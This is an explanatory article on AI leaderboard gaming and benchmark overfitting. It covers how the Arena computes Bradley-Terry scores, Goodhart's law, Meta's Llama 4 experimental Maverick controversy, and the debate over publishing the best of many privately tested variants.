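# Leaderboard gaming and benchmark overfitting among frontier AI developers

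## How are AI models ranked, and why do developers want to rank high?

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores on a common test. The best-known leaderboards rank large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers of the most capable LLMs compete for the top places. Leaderboard gaming means raising a model's rank by methods that do not make the model better in general. Benchmark overfitting is a broader term for any improvement on a particular test that does not carry over to other measures of the same ability, whether or not anyone intended it.

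### Static benchmarks, votes and composite indexes

The oldest kind of ranking uses a static benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of grading. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. MMLU, for instance, is a large multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix bugs in real software, and a fix counts as correct if it passes a set of automated tests.

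Such tests are cheap and anyone can repeat them, which is part of why they dominated the field, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The same paper lists their drawbacks. The questions have set answers, while people mostly make open-ended requests of chatbots. For many complex tasks, nobody can write down a single right answer. And because the questions stay the same, they can end up in the text developers use to train their models, a problem known as contamination.

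A second kind of ranking uses votes instead of a fixed question set. The main example is the Arena, a public website where users write their own prompts and vote between two anonymous answers. Other rankings combine features of both kinds. Some use weekly programming contests, which supply new questions with definite answers, and others use fixed questions but have another language model judge the answers in place of a person.

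A composite index, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index or the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into a single score. One leaked or faulty test does less damage in an average of ten than on its own, but the faults of each test still affect the index, and its compiler has to decide how much weight to give each one. That decision can affect what developers work on. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) treats competition between developers as a game in which each one divides its investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics to win as many comparisons as possible. In that game, giving one capability more weight makes improving it more valuable to every developer, all else equal.

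### One battle on the Arena

Researchers at UC Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego opened the site in April 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The ratings that Raman and colleagues analysed, which run to September 2026, cover 422 models from 59 organisations.

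A battle starts when a visitor types a prompt. The site doesn't suggest prompts because its founders wanted requests that resemble real use. The platform then draws two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor may continue the conversation before voting. The visitor can vote for either model, declare a tie or mark both answers as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. To keep the voting blind, Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to filter out conversations that named a model or its maker.

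The visitor does not choose which models appear. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles are between two public models. The other battles can include a private variant, an unreleased version that a developer tests under an anonymous label. Public models mostly have equal chances of being drawn, though new and leading ones may appear more often. The site lists a public model once its rating has settled and it has received at least 1,000 votes, usually more.

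### From votes to a score

Counting how often each model wins would be the simplest way to rank them, but a model that met weak opponents would then look better than it is. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that turns wins and losses between pairs into one strength number per competitor. If A and B are the scores of two models, the probability that a voter prefers the first is

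$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(A-B)/400}}$$

For a 100-point lead, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, adding 1 gives 1.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 64%. The results for other leads are as follows.

| Lead in Arena points | Expected share of votes for the higher model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 11 | 51.6% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 150 | 70% |

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 500 points to every model's score would change no prediction, so a score of 1400 has no meaning without the other models' scores. The number 400 is a convention from the Elo system for rating chess players. Chiang and colleagues write the same statistical model with natural logarithms, and multiplying their coefficients by 400/ln 10, or roughly 174, converts them to points on the Elo-like scale.

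The Arena uses the formula to find the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 battles against B, and B wins 57 of 100 against C. The first result puts A about 100 points above B, and the second puts B about 50 above C, so A should beat C around 70% of the time even if the two have never been compared. If they have been compared and A won only 60% of those battles, the scores will be a compromise among the three results.

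The Arena originally published Elo scores, which update after each result. Chiang and colleagues say they switched to Bradley-Terry scores because these are better for statistical estimation. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) dates the switch to December 2023 and describes a comparison of ranking systems in which Elo's results depended heavily on the user's settings. Bradley-Terry did well in that comparison only when battles were spread evenly across models; otherwise a new model could look stronger than it was. The Arena reweights its votes to correct for unequal sampling, which removes a systematic bias but doesn't reduce the noise in a small sample.

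If a model has 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents whose strength is already known, chance alone will typically move its share of wins by about 1.6 percentage points, ignoring ties. That is roughly 11 points on the Arena's scale, so an 11-point lead between two newly listed models could easily be due to luck. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many.

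The Arena publishes confidence intervals for this reason. In the 2024 design, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose interval lay entirely above its own, so models that the votes could not separate shared a rank. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that by March 2026 the Arena no longer allowed ties. They also show how small the differences between ranks can be, with the first-place model beating the twentieth-place model in only 58% of votes. By the formula, that is a gap of about 56 points, or three points per place on average, and a model with a three-point lead would win 50.4% of the time.

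The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one number can describe a model's strength, but real models are better at some tasks than others. Raman and colleagues compared each developer's best model across eight categories of prompt and found that Google's and Meta's models were relatively stronger in creative writing and long exchanges, and relatively weaker in coding and mathematics. An overall Arena score averages over these differences, so it also depends on what visitors happen to ask.

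### What a high place is worth to a developer

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) call the Arena the de facto standard for comparing generative models and say it greatly influences the press, industry and academia. Several of them work for Cohere, a developer that enters its own models, so they have both inside knowledge of the competition and a stake in it. Hays and colleagues at MIT similarly write that consumers, investors and technology companies treat Arena rankings as a credible signal of quality.

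Google used such a signal to promote its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in spring 2025. It released an update of the model on 6 May, two weeks before its annual developer conference. The launch post, *Build rich, interactive web apps with an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*, announced that the model now led WebDev Arena, a sister ranking in which people vote between web applications built by models, and that it stood 147 points above its predecessor. By the formula, that lead corresponds to winning about 70% of votes against the older version. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, published the same day, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) found the first place notable because it had belonged to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Google's competitor Anthropic. Google repeated the message at the conference. Its *Gemini 2.5* gave the model's WebDev Arena score as 1415 and added that the model led every LMArena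 leaderboard.

*Gaming the Arena* (Hind, 2025) draws on media studies and the sociology of science to study LMArena. It argues that a "viral" desire to capture attention, inside the AI community and beyond it, drives what Hind calls the "arena-ization" of AI innovation, because attention helps companies scale and sell their products. On this account, developers game the Arena mainly to get attention. The paper interprets how one platform works and does not measure how many customers a first-place ranking brings in.

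Raman and colleagues matched Arena scores with traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers reach many companies' models. Models within 150 points of the Arena's leader accounted for 70% of the matched tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text). A good model will tend to earn both votes and customers, so this doesn't show that high rank causes use, and Raman and colleagues don't claim that it does. OpenRouter also carries only part of the world's traffic. Its traffic became less concentrated between January 2025 and August 2026, which is evidence against the idea that first place takes everything. Over that period, the effective number of developers in use, a measure that accounts for how evenly traffic is spread, rose 2.7-fold.

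A developer may also want to rank first within a category, such as open, cheap or fast models. That would explain why, as Hays and colleagues point out, companies regularly enter models with no chance of leading the whole table. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI released open-weight models (models whose internal parameters anyone may download) that were clearly weaker than its flagship.

A small gain in score now moves a model up more places than it used to, because the top models' scores are closer together. According to Raman and colleagues, the gap between the first-place and tenth-place models shrank by 53% from July 2024 to September 2026, the gap to twentieth place by 61%, and the gap to fiftieth by 66%. Developers also seem to work hardest where they are behind. Trailing the best rival by 10 more points in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in that category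 at the next release. Chance could explain some of this, since an unluckily low score tends to be followed by a higher one, but the paper's checks suggest that it does not explain all of it. It is unclear whether the leaderboard causes the pattern, because companies would have reason to fix their weak spots even if they never looked at a ranking.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry about these rankings is known as Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy and observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

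Both wordings leave open how the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In each, a proxy stands in for a goal that nobody can observe directly. On a leaderboard, the goal is a model's usefulness or general ability, and the proxy is its score.

Regressional Goodhart arises because every imperfect proxy contains error. The measured score M is the true quality G plus noise, so picking the highest M selects for both high quality and lucky noise. The model in first place on a leaderboard therefore probably owes part of its lead to a favourable run of votes. For example, if the true strengths of a group of models and the noise in their scores are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 20 and 10 points respectively, the best estimate for a model that scores 40 points above the group's average is that its true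 strength is only 32 points above it.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect cannot be avoided. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless calls it the easiest form to beat, because a reader who knows how large the errors are can mark down extreme scores, as in the example. The harm depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do only mild harm. But if very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large differences in quality, higher scores among the top entries go with lower quality.

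Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its relation to the goal no longer holds. For example, a mathematics benchmark may separate models well when they score between 30% and 70%, but near 100%, the remaining differences in score may come mostly from questions with wrong answer keys.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone optimizes a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as its example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so length and quality rise together. A developer who trains a model to write longer answers may win more votes without adding any information.

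Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. If a developer knows that customers will choose by benchmark score and trains a model on the benchmark's questions, the score becomes a worse guide for those customers. This variant differs from the others in who acts rather than in the statistics, and the second party can cause the collapse through any of the other three mechanisms. The developer doesn't have to be malicious; it only has to want a high score when the public wants a good model.

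### Four practices that people call gaming

Discussions of leaderboards often use the word "gaming" for quite different practices. Four of them should be considered separately because they raise scores in different ways and call for different remedies.

One way to rank higher is to test several versions of a model and publish only the one that scored highest. Some of the winner's score is luck, so this is a pure case of regressional Goodhart. Hays and colleagues compare extra entries to lottery tickets, because even an exact copy of a model gets its own draw of votes and so another chance of ranking first. The practice does not require deceit, since Arena's rules allow every provider to test multiple variants before a release, within the limits of its system. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena defended such testing as a way for providers to find their best models, but it can do that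 and still inflate the winner's score.

A developer can also tune a model to the grader by training it to produce whatever the voters, or an automatic judge, tend to reward. This can also be innocent. Developers routinely train chatbots on human preferences, and Arena shares conversation data from its tests of unreleased models with the companies concerned to help them improve. It becomes a problem when voters prefer answers that aren't better, which a developer who has only the votes to go by may not notice.

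A developer that knowingly trains a model on test material is cheating, but this can also happen by accident. Models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public internet, where people post and discuss benchmark questions. A company that doesn't filter this text well enough can end up with a contaminated model. Outsiders can't tell from the score whether the contamination was deliberate.

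The last practice is choosing the test setup, which includes the harness, the software that supplies the prompts and tools, handles memory and sets the number of attempts. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar situation, in which an agent finds and changes another cause of the result that the designers of a measure had assumed was constant. Every test needs a setup, so choosing one is not wrong in itself. Even on the Arena, a provider may choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. But if two honest companies each pick the setup in which their own model does best, their scores should not be compared directly.

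Any of the four can occur with or without dishonest intent, and several can occur in one launch. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models, and they noted that nothing at the time guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to the public. A developer is dishonest when it misleads people about what it did, for instance by letting them believe that its released model earned a score that came from another version. Arena's current rules address this by requiring a provider that wants a score published before a model's release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models will be identical.

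## What happened with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena?

On Saturday, 5 April 2025, Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which was still in training. Expectations were high, partly because the Chinese startup DeepSeek had recently attracted a lot of attention with its own open-weight model. The Verge, in *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), cited a report by The Information that Meta had repeatedly postponed the launch because the model fell short of internal expectations.

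### The announcement and its small print

Meta claimed in its launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks. It also advertised Maverick's performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, used the same words in his launch post, which Willison reproduced. The score put Meta in second place on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

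The experimental chat version was a different model from the Maverick that people could download. Two different models can share a name because developers build a chatbot in stages. They first train an LLM on a huge amount of text and then, in post-training, teach it to respond to people. Meta said it post-trained Maverick in three steps: light training on example answers, reinforcement learning on harder prompts, and light training on preferences between answers. A developer can redo post-training differently and get a model that has much the same knowledge but a different style of response.

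Meta did not explain how it had made the experimental version, and said only in the small print of its launch material that it was "optimized for conversationality". Meta also said that balancing types of input, reasoning and conversational ability was the biggest challenge in post-training Maverick, so a version tuned for conversation may well have been worse at something else. Nothing in the announcement showed that a single model had earned both the benchmark results claimed for Maverick and the experimental version's Arena score of 1417. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, treats the Arena score as a marketing claim and keeps it separate from the benchmark tables in Meta's model card.

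Users noticed that the Arena's Maverick behaved very differently from the one on commercial hosting services, even with the system prompt that Meta recommended, as Nathan Lambert wrote two days after the launch in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), a newsletter post. The Verge credits the news site TechCrunch with first reporting the reason. Lambert called the Arena results "fake", which goes too far, since real visitors had voted on a real model's answers. But nobody outside Meta could download that model. Simon Willison told The Verge that the second place had really impressed him and that he was kicking himself for not reading the small print. He said the score was now "completely worthless to me" because he could not use the model behind it.

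On 7 April, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the Arena responded that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human preferences. The Arena promised to update its policies and add the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard. It also released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, including the prompts, both answers and the votes, so that anyone could see what voters had liked.

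### What the answers looked like

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers than its opponents, with more formatting and frequent emoji. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter found it hard to locate a single answer that did not open with praise such as "That's a very insightful question!" The reader said that simple questions often got 1,000 words or more, full of numbered lists, bold type and jokes, and that the actual answer sometimes came after 500 words. This is one annoyed reader's impression and not a count, but it agrees with The Decoder on length, formatting and emoji.

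According to Surge AI, a data vendor and harsh critic of the Arena, the model responded to "what time is it?" with several bulleted options, using bold text and emoji, and avoided answering the question. If it had no access to a clock, it could have said so in one sentence.

Users who tried the downloadable Maverick quickly noticed that it lacked this expressive style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Lambert thought the released model was "quite smart" and had a reasonable tone. He thought the Arena version's juvenile character was ruining the launch's technical reputation, because that version was the easiest to find and talk to. If he is right, the tuning that won over voters also put off the specialists whom a high rank was supposed to impress.

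It is harder to establish how much of the score came from style. The Arena offers style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the score. With style control on, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth. LMArena's April 2025 analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also adjusted for emoji and for how cheerful an answer sounded. The experimental version again ranked lower than in the ordinary table, as did xAI's Grok 3, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

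Even so, fifth place is far above where the released model ended up. Either these adjustments miss part of the style that appealed to voters, such as the compliments and jokes, or voters also preferred the content of the experimental version's answers. The data can't show which explanation is right, because nobody tested the same content in both styles on voters. The platform's researchers warn that their analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go together with better answers.

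### From second place to 32nd

The Arena added the downloadable Maverick within days. By 12 April it stood in 32nd place, as The Decoder reported, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put it at 35th when he interviewed Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later that spring. The experimental version had meanwhile disappeared from the top of the table. A screenshot from 17 April in Willison's *25 posts tagged “chatbot-arena”* shows these five models in the lead:

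| Model | Arena score | Expected share of votes for a model with 1417 points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1439 | 47% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1407 | 51% |
| Grok 3 | 1402 | 52% |
| GPT-4.5 | 1398 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1392 | 54% |

The last column applies the Arena's formula to the score that Meta advertised. The experimental version would have had close to even odds against these opponents. It ranked second, ten points ahead of GPT-4o, which means that about 51 voters in 100 would prefer it to GPT-4o. Tuning that sways a few voters in every hundred is therefore enough to change the order at the top.

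The gap between the two Mavericks was larger. The released model ranked nearly thirty places below Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it had fewer than 1392 points and trailed the experimental version by more than 25. Voters choosing between the two would therefore have preferred the experimental version at least 54% of the time, and probably much more often, given how many models ranked between them. But a fall of thirty places sounds much more dramatic than the difference in win rate, since even with a gap of 150 points, the released Maverick would still win three battles in ten.

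A low Arena rank does not show that the released model was bad. The Decoder pointed out that the same leaderboard placed the older Qwen 2.5 above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Maverick ranked higher on other measures. It scored 49 at launch on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and just behind GPT-4o at 50. DeepSeek's V3 led the non-reasoning models in the comparison with 53. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 that Epoch was tracking when Maverick came out.

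Maverick did much worse on long texts. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tests whether models can keep track of characters and events over a long narrative. At 120,000 tokens, Maverick got 28.1% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6%. The smaller Scout got 15.6%, although Meta had advertised that its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) was ten million tokens. Overall, Maverick was a respectable model with a serious weakness, which a customer could not have learned from either the 1417 points or the 32nd place.

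### Meta's defence

Meta acknowledged using a different version. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimized version that "also performs well on LMArena". Singh and colleagues' count of Meta's private variants supports her statement that the company experiments with variants. Gabriel added that Meta looked forward to seeing how developers would customize the released model.

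Zuckerberg was more direct in his interview with Patel. He said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top" of the Arena, and that the released model ranked lower because it had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025). He called many benchmarks "quite easily gameable" and said that the Arena and similar tests were often skewed towards uses that ordinary people don't have. As evidence, he cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he considered a great model even though it was not near the top. He said Meta would rather go by what people value in its products.

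He has a point about the Arena, but it is an odd defence of the launch, because Meta had advertised its Arena score a few weeks earlier. If tuning makes a high place easy to get, Maverick's score of 1417 was weak evidence of its quality even then.

Meta has a better case on the rules. The Arena's rules did not explicitly forbid entering a customized model, as The Verge and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* both acknowledged despite their headlines, and the Arena tightened them only afterwards. Meta had also labelled the entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and used the word "experimental" in the same sentence as the score, so a close reader could have worked out that the score might belong to another model.

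The label did not make this obvious. The first-place model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was listed as "Gemini-2.5-Pro-Exp-03-25", and people could already use it under that name. A reader familiar with Google's naming could reasonably take "experimental" to mean an early release of the real product. Heise online noted that Meta had labelled its model correctly but had not mentioned that the results did not apply to the freely available one. One sentence saying so would have prevented most of the confusion. Meta did disclose the facts, but even Willison, who documents model releases closely, missed the disclosure.

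### Test sets and "fudged" results

In the days after the launch, a more serious rumour spread that Meta had trained the Llama 4 models to do well on benchmarks while hiding their real limitations. This accusation is separate from the Arena affair, though critics sometimes conflated the two. The Arena has no fixed set of questions for a model to memorize, so training on test sets could not explain the Arena score of 1417. Meta's use of a special chat version is also not evidence that it trained on test questions.

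Al-Dahle denied on X that Meta had trained on test sets, calling the claim "simply not true" and adding that "we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality people saw to the companies hosting the models, which he said needed several days to get their implementations right. This is plausible for some of the complaints, and Lambert also suspected that hosting problems caused the strangest long-context results. But hosting problems do not explain why the Maverick on the Arena differed from the one everyone else used, because they were two different models.

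Neither The Verge nor The Decoder reported any evidence that Meta had trained on test sets, and the claim remains an allegation. Al-Dahle's denial is hard for outsiders to check because doing so would require access to the training data. The denial also does not rule out accidental contamination, a problem that heise online noted is not unique to Meta.

The affair returned to the news in January 2026, when Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave an interview to the Financial Times. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that "results were fudged a little bit". He explained that the team had raised its scores by not using the same model for every benchmark. Many took this as a confession because LeCun was a senior figure at the company.

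LeCun supported part of what the critics had said by confirming that the team used more than one model. He also gave a motive, which Gabriel's mention of experiments had left vague. His statement may apply beyond the Arena. If the team also used different models for the static benchmarks, then no single version of Maverick produced the results in the launch announcement. But in the quoted remarks, LeCun does not name the benchmarks or say how many models were involved, and the remarks are also consistent with what was already public, that the team used one model for the Arena and another for everything else. He did not say that anyone had trained on test sets.

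He had also recently said that he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's LLM project since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, so he was not a close witness. He was leaving to start a company based on a rival approach, and in the same interview he called LLMs a dead end on the road to superintelligence. The Decoder's article includes no reply from Meta.

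LeCun said that after the episode Zuckerberg was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", and that he sidelined the company's entire generative AI organization. Many of its members had left by the time of the interview, and LeCun expected many more to follow.

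## How much does testing many private variants raise a score?

Meta tried many versions on the Arena before it released Llama 4, including the experimental Maverick. Publishing only the highest-scoring of N tested versions, called best-of-N selection, raises the expected score even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues argue that this practice distorted the Arena's rankings, and the Arena replied that the effect is minimal.

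The two sides disagree less about the statistics than their language suggests. For 50 identical versions, they calculate gains of 11 and 18 points. The gain can be several times larger if voters like some versions more than others. They mainly disagree about whether that larger gain is a distortion or a sign of a better model.

### How researchers counted the variants

The Arena does not announce which private variants it is testing, and it appears to remove their battles from the data it publishes. Singh and colleagues therefore collected their own data with a script that took part in 5,864 battles from January to March 2025, about 150 a day. The script asked both models "Who are you?", then asked an easy question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these votes should not have affected the rankings.

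Most models' responses named a developer. Llama and Meta appeared in 73 responses from a variant labelled "kronus", and Google appeared in 220 from one labelled "enigma". The researchers attributed a variant to a company when its responses consistently named that company. They assigned 64 variants to ten providers this way and could not place another 14. On the main leaderboard, they counted 27 variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. A smaller sample from the Arena's separate ranking for questions about images added 16 more from Meta, for a total of 43. They found none from academic labs.

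These counts are estimates, and the evidence is thin for some variants. Seven of Meta's 27 were labeled "unicorn-engine" plus a number, and the researchers attributed all seven to Meta from a total of 18 responses, with only one response each for two of them. A model can also be wrong about its origin. Several variants called themselves ChatGPT, but the researchers recognized from their labels that they belonged to the Arena's own research project. Nvidia's variants described themselves as built on Meta's Llama, so Meta's count may include another company's adaptation of Llama. However, the Arena does not dispute the number 27 in its reply. In the abstract of the version presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Singh and colleagues keep the number but no longer name Meta. They write that "one provider" tested 27 variants before one model went public in second place.

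Llama 4 was a family of models of different sizes, and some of the 27 variants may have been early versions that later ones replaced, so it would also be wrong to treat them as 27 candidates for one place on the leaderboard. Nobody outside Meta and the Arena knows what the variants scored, so the study can't show how many points Meta gained.

The researchers suspect that the practice began before the period their data covers. In November 2024, an experimental Gemini model took first place on the 14th, a new version of ChatGPT-4o displaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model retook the lead on the 21st. They consider it unlikely that a company could lead twice in one week without testing several variants in parallel. That is a reasonable guess, but Google could already have had a new version ready for release.

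Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, and the study began with its entries. After Cohere submitted its Aya Expanse model, they noticed that it appeared in fewer battles than its proprietary competitors, and they contacted the Arena in November 2024. They say they learned in those discussions that some providers were privately testing multiple variants. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check their interpretation carefully. It is less of a concern for their counts, because they list every label with sample responses and invite companies to correct mistakes.

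### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a company tests N versions whose measured scores all come from the same distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that one measured score is at most x. The highest of the N scores is at most x only if all of them are, which has probability F(x) multiplied by itself N times. From this, Singh and colleagues derive how far the expected best score lies above the expected score of a single version:

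$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } N] - \mathbb{E}[\text{single}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left( F(x) - F(x)^N \right) dx$$

A fraction gets smaller when multiplied by itself, so the difference is positive whenever the scores vary at all. For example, if a single version has a 50% chance of scoring 1200 or below, the better of two has only a 25% chance. The company gets this gain just by looking at the scores before it chooses.

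The size of the gain depends on how much the measured scores vary, and there are two reasons why they do. One is noise, because each version gets a finite number of votes. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of an Arena score is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The other is that the versions may really differ. Singh and colleagues combine the two in an approximate formula:

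$$\text{gain} \approx \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2} \times \sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

The first σ is the standard deviation of the versions' true scores, and the second is the standard error from the votes. For 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, the formula gives a gain of 17.7 points. This is somewhat too high, because the second factor is an approximation that overshoots for small N. At N = 50 it equals 2.80, but the highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. Using 2.25 instead gives a gain of about 14 points.

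More votes reduce the noise in the scores but don't change the true differences between versions. As votes accumulate, the gain from testing many versions therefore shrinks toward zero if the versions are identical, but part of it remains if they differ.

Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but the revised paper gives two results for it. In the list of findings, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points. In the main text and the appendix, testing 20 variants raises it by about 50. Both can't be true of the same simulation, because testing more variants can't lower the expected best score. The second figure is the one to use, because the appendix explains it. The first may be left over from an earlier version of the paper, since the Arena disputed a claim of more than 100 points in its reply.

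Even the lower figure depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires their measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires about 65, roughly ten times the noise from 3,000 votes. Most of the simulated gain therefore comes from these assumed differences, and the simulation can't show how large the differences are for real models.

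A second simulation illustrates how unequal access to private testing can affect rankings. One company's models are weaker on average, but it tests several and submits the best, while its competitor submits a single model without testing. The company with the weaker models can still rank higher. The same would happen if both companies were allowed to test but only one knew it could.

### Two tests with Cohere's models

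To see the effect on real voters, the researchers entered pairs of Cohere's own Aya Vision models in the Arena in March 2025. They used only two versions at a time to limit the demand on volunteers' time. One pair was two identical copies of the smaller model, and the researchers didn't tell the Arena that they were identical. The other pair was two different versions of the larger model, both rated by Cohere's internal tests as strong candidates for release. Each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks.

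| Pair | Lower score | Higher score | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies (Aya Vision 8B) | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 4 |
| Two different versions (Aya Vision 32B) | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 9 |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects to the first result because the confidence intervals of the two copies overlap. It also points out that the researchers had left out the intervals, although the Arena had supplied them. The revised paper includes them. The Arena is right that a 17-point gap between two copies is ordinary noise. If these are 95% intervals, as is usual, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average.

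The researchers knew that the copies were equally good. They were arguing that a company could publish the 1069 and discard the 1052, and the objection does not refute that. With errors of this size, picking the higher score from two identical copies gains about 6 points on average. The Arena also said there was no evidence that the copies' rankings would differ. That answer was stronger when models with overlapping intervals could share a rank. The Arena has since stopped allowing ties, as Hays and colleagues noted in March 2026, so a lucky draw can now change the rank that readers see.

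The second pair's intervals also overlap slightly, but its 38-point gap is a little more than twice its standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about 3 out of 100 such pairs, so voters probably did prefer one version. By the Arena's formula, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of the time. However, this is a single pair, and the paper describes the scores as the "extreme ends" of those obtained, so it is unclear whether there were other measurements in between.

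### The Arena's reply

The Arena called the claim of a 100-point gain a significant overstatement. It argued that the plot in the original paper had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena, because the researchers had drawn numbers from normal distributions with a variance they chose themselves. In the Arena's own simulation, which started from its real data and tested identical models, the best score was about 11 points too high after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

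That is close to the 14 points from the exact calculation and not far from the 17.7 in the revised paper, so the two sides roughly agree on the effect of pure luck but describe it differently. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena's technical note on the simulation, calls the differences negligible. They are small in terms of votes, since a model with an 11-point lead wins 51.6% of the time. But 11 points could move a model up three or four places, because adjacent models in the top twenty were only about three points apart on average in March 2026.

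The note's more fundamental criticism is that the simulation mixes up luck in the votes with real differences between models. The Arena says that luck fades because it keeps collecting new votes, and that real differences are not a problem because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". In its public reply, it concludes that any non-trivial boost must come from substantial improvements to the model.

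The distinction is correct, and the original paper should have made it more clearly. But the conclusion also assumes that a model voters prefer is a better model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies pick versions that suit the Arena's voters but are no better elsewhere. More votes would not settle this, because they would only make the estimate of voters' preferences more precise.

On fairness, the Arena replied that any provider may submit as many public and private variants as it likes if the system has capacity, and that large labs submit more because they develop more models. It gave Cohere as an example, saying it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies like xAI or OpenAI. But Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never tested privately before their study and that its variants on the main leaderboard were part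 of their experiments. At least some of the nine were therefore tests of the practice in dispute, which makes the example weaker evidence of fairness.

The Arena also rejected the charge that it had an "unstated policy", and each side is partly right. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site at the time, published its rules for testing on 1 March 2024. On 30 April, Willison (2024) quoted the passage that lets companies test unreleased models under anonymous labels, so anyone who followed the Arena closely could have known about private testing. But the rules did not explicitly state that a company could test several variants of one model, which favoured the companies that knew they could, even if the option was open to all. The Arena implicitly conceded the omission in its reply by promising to state explicitly in future that all providers may test several variants.

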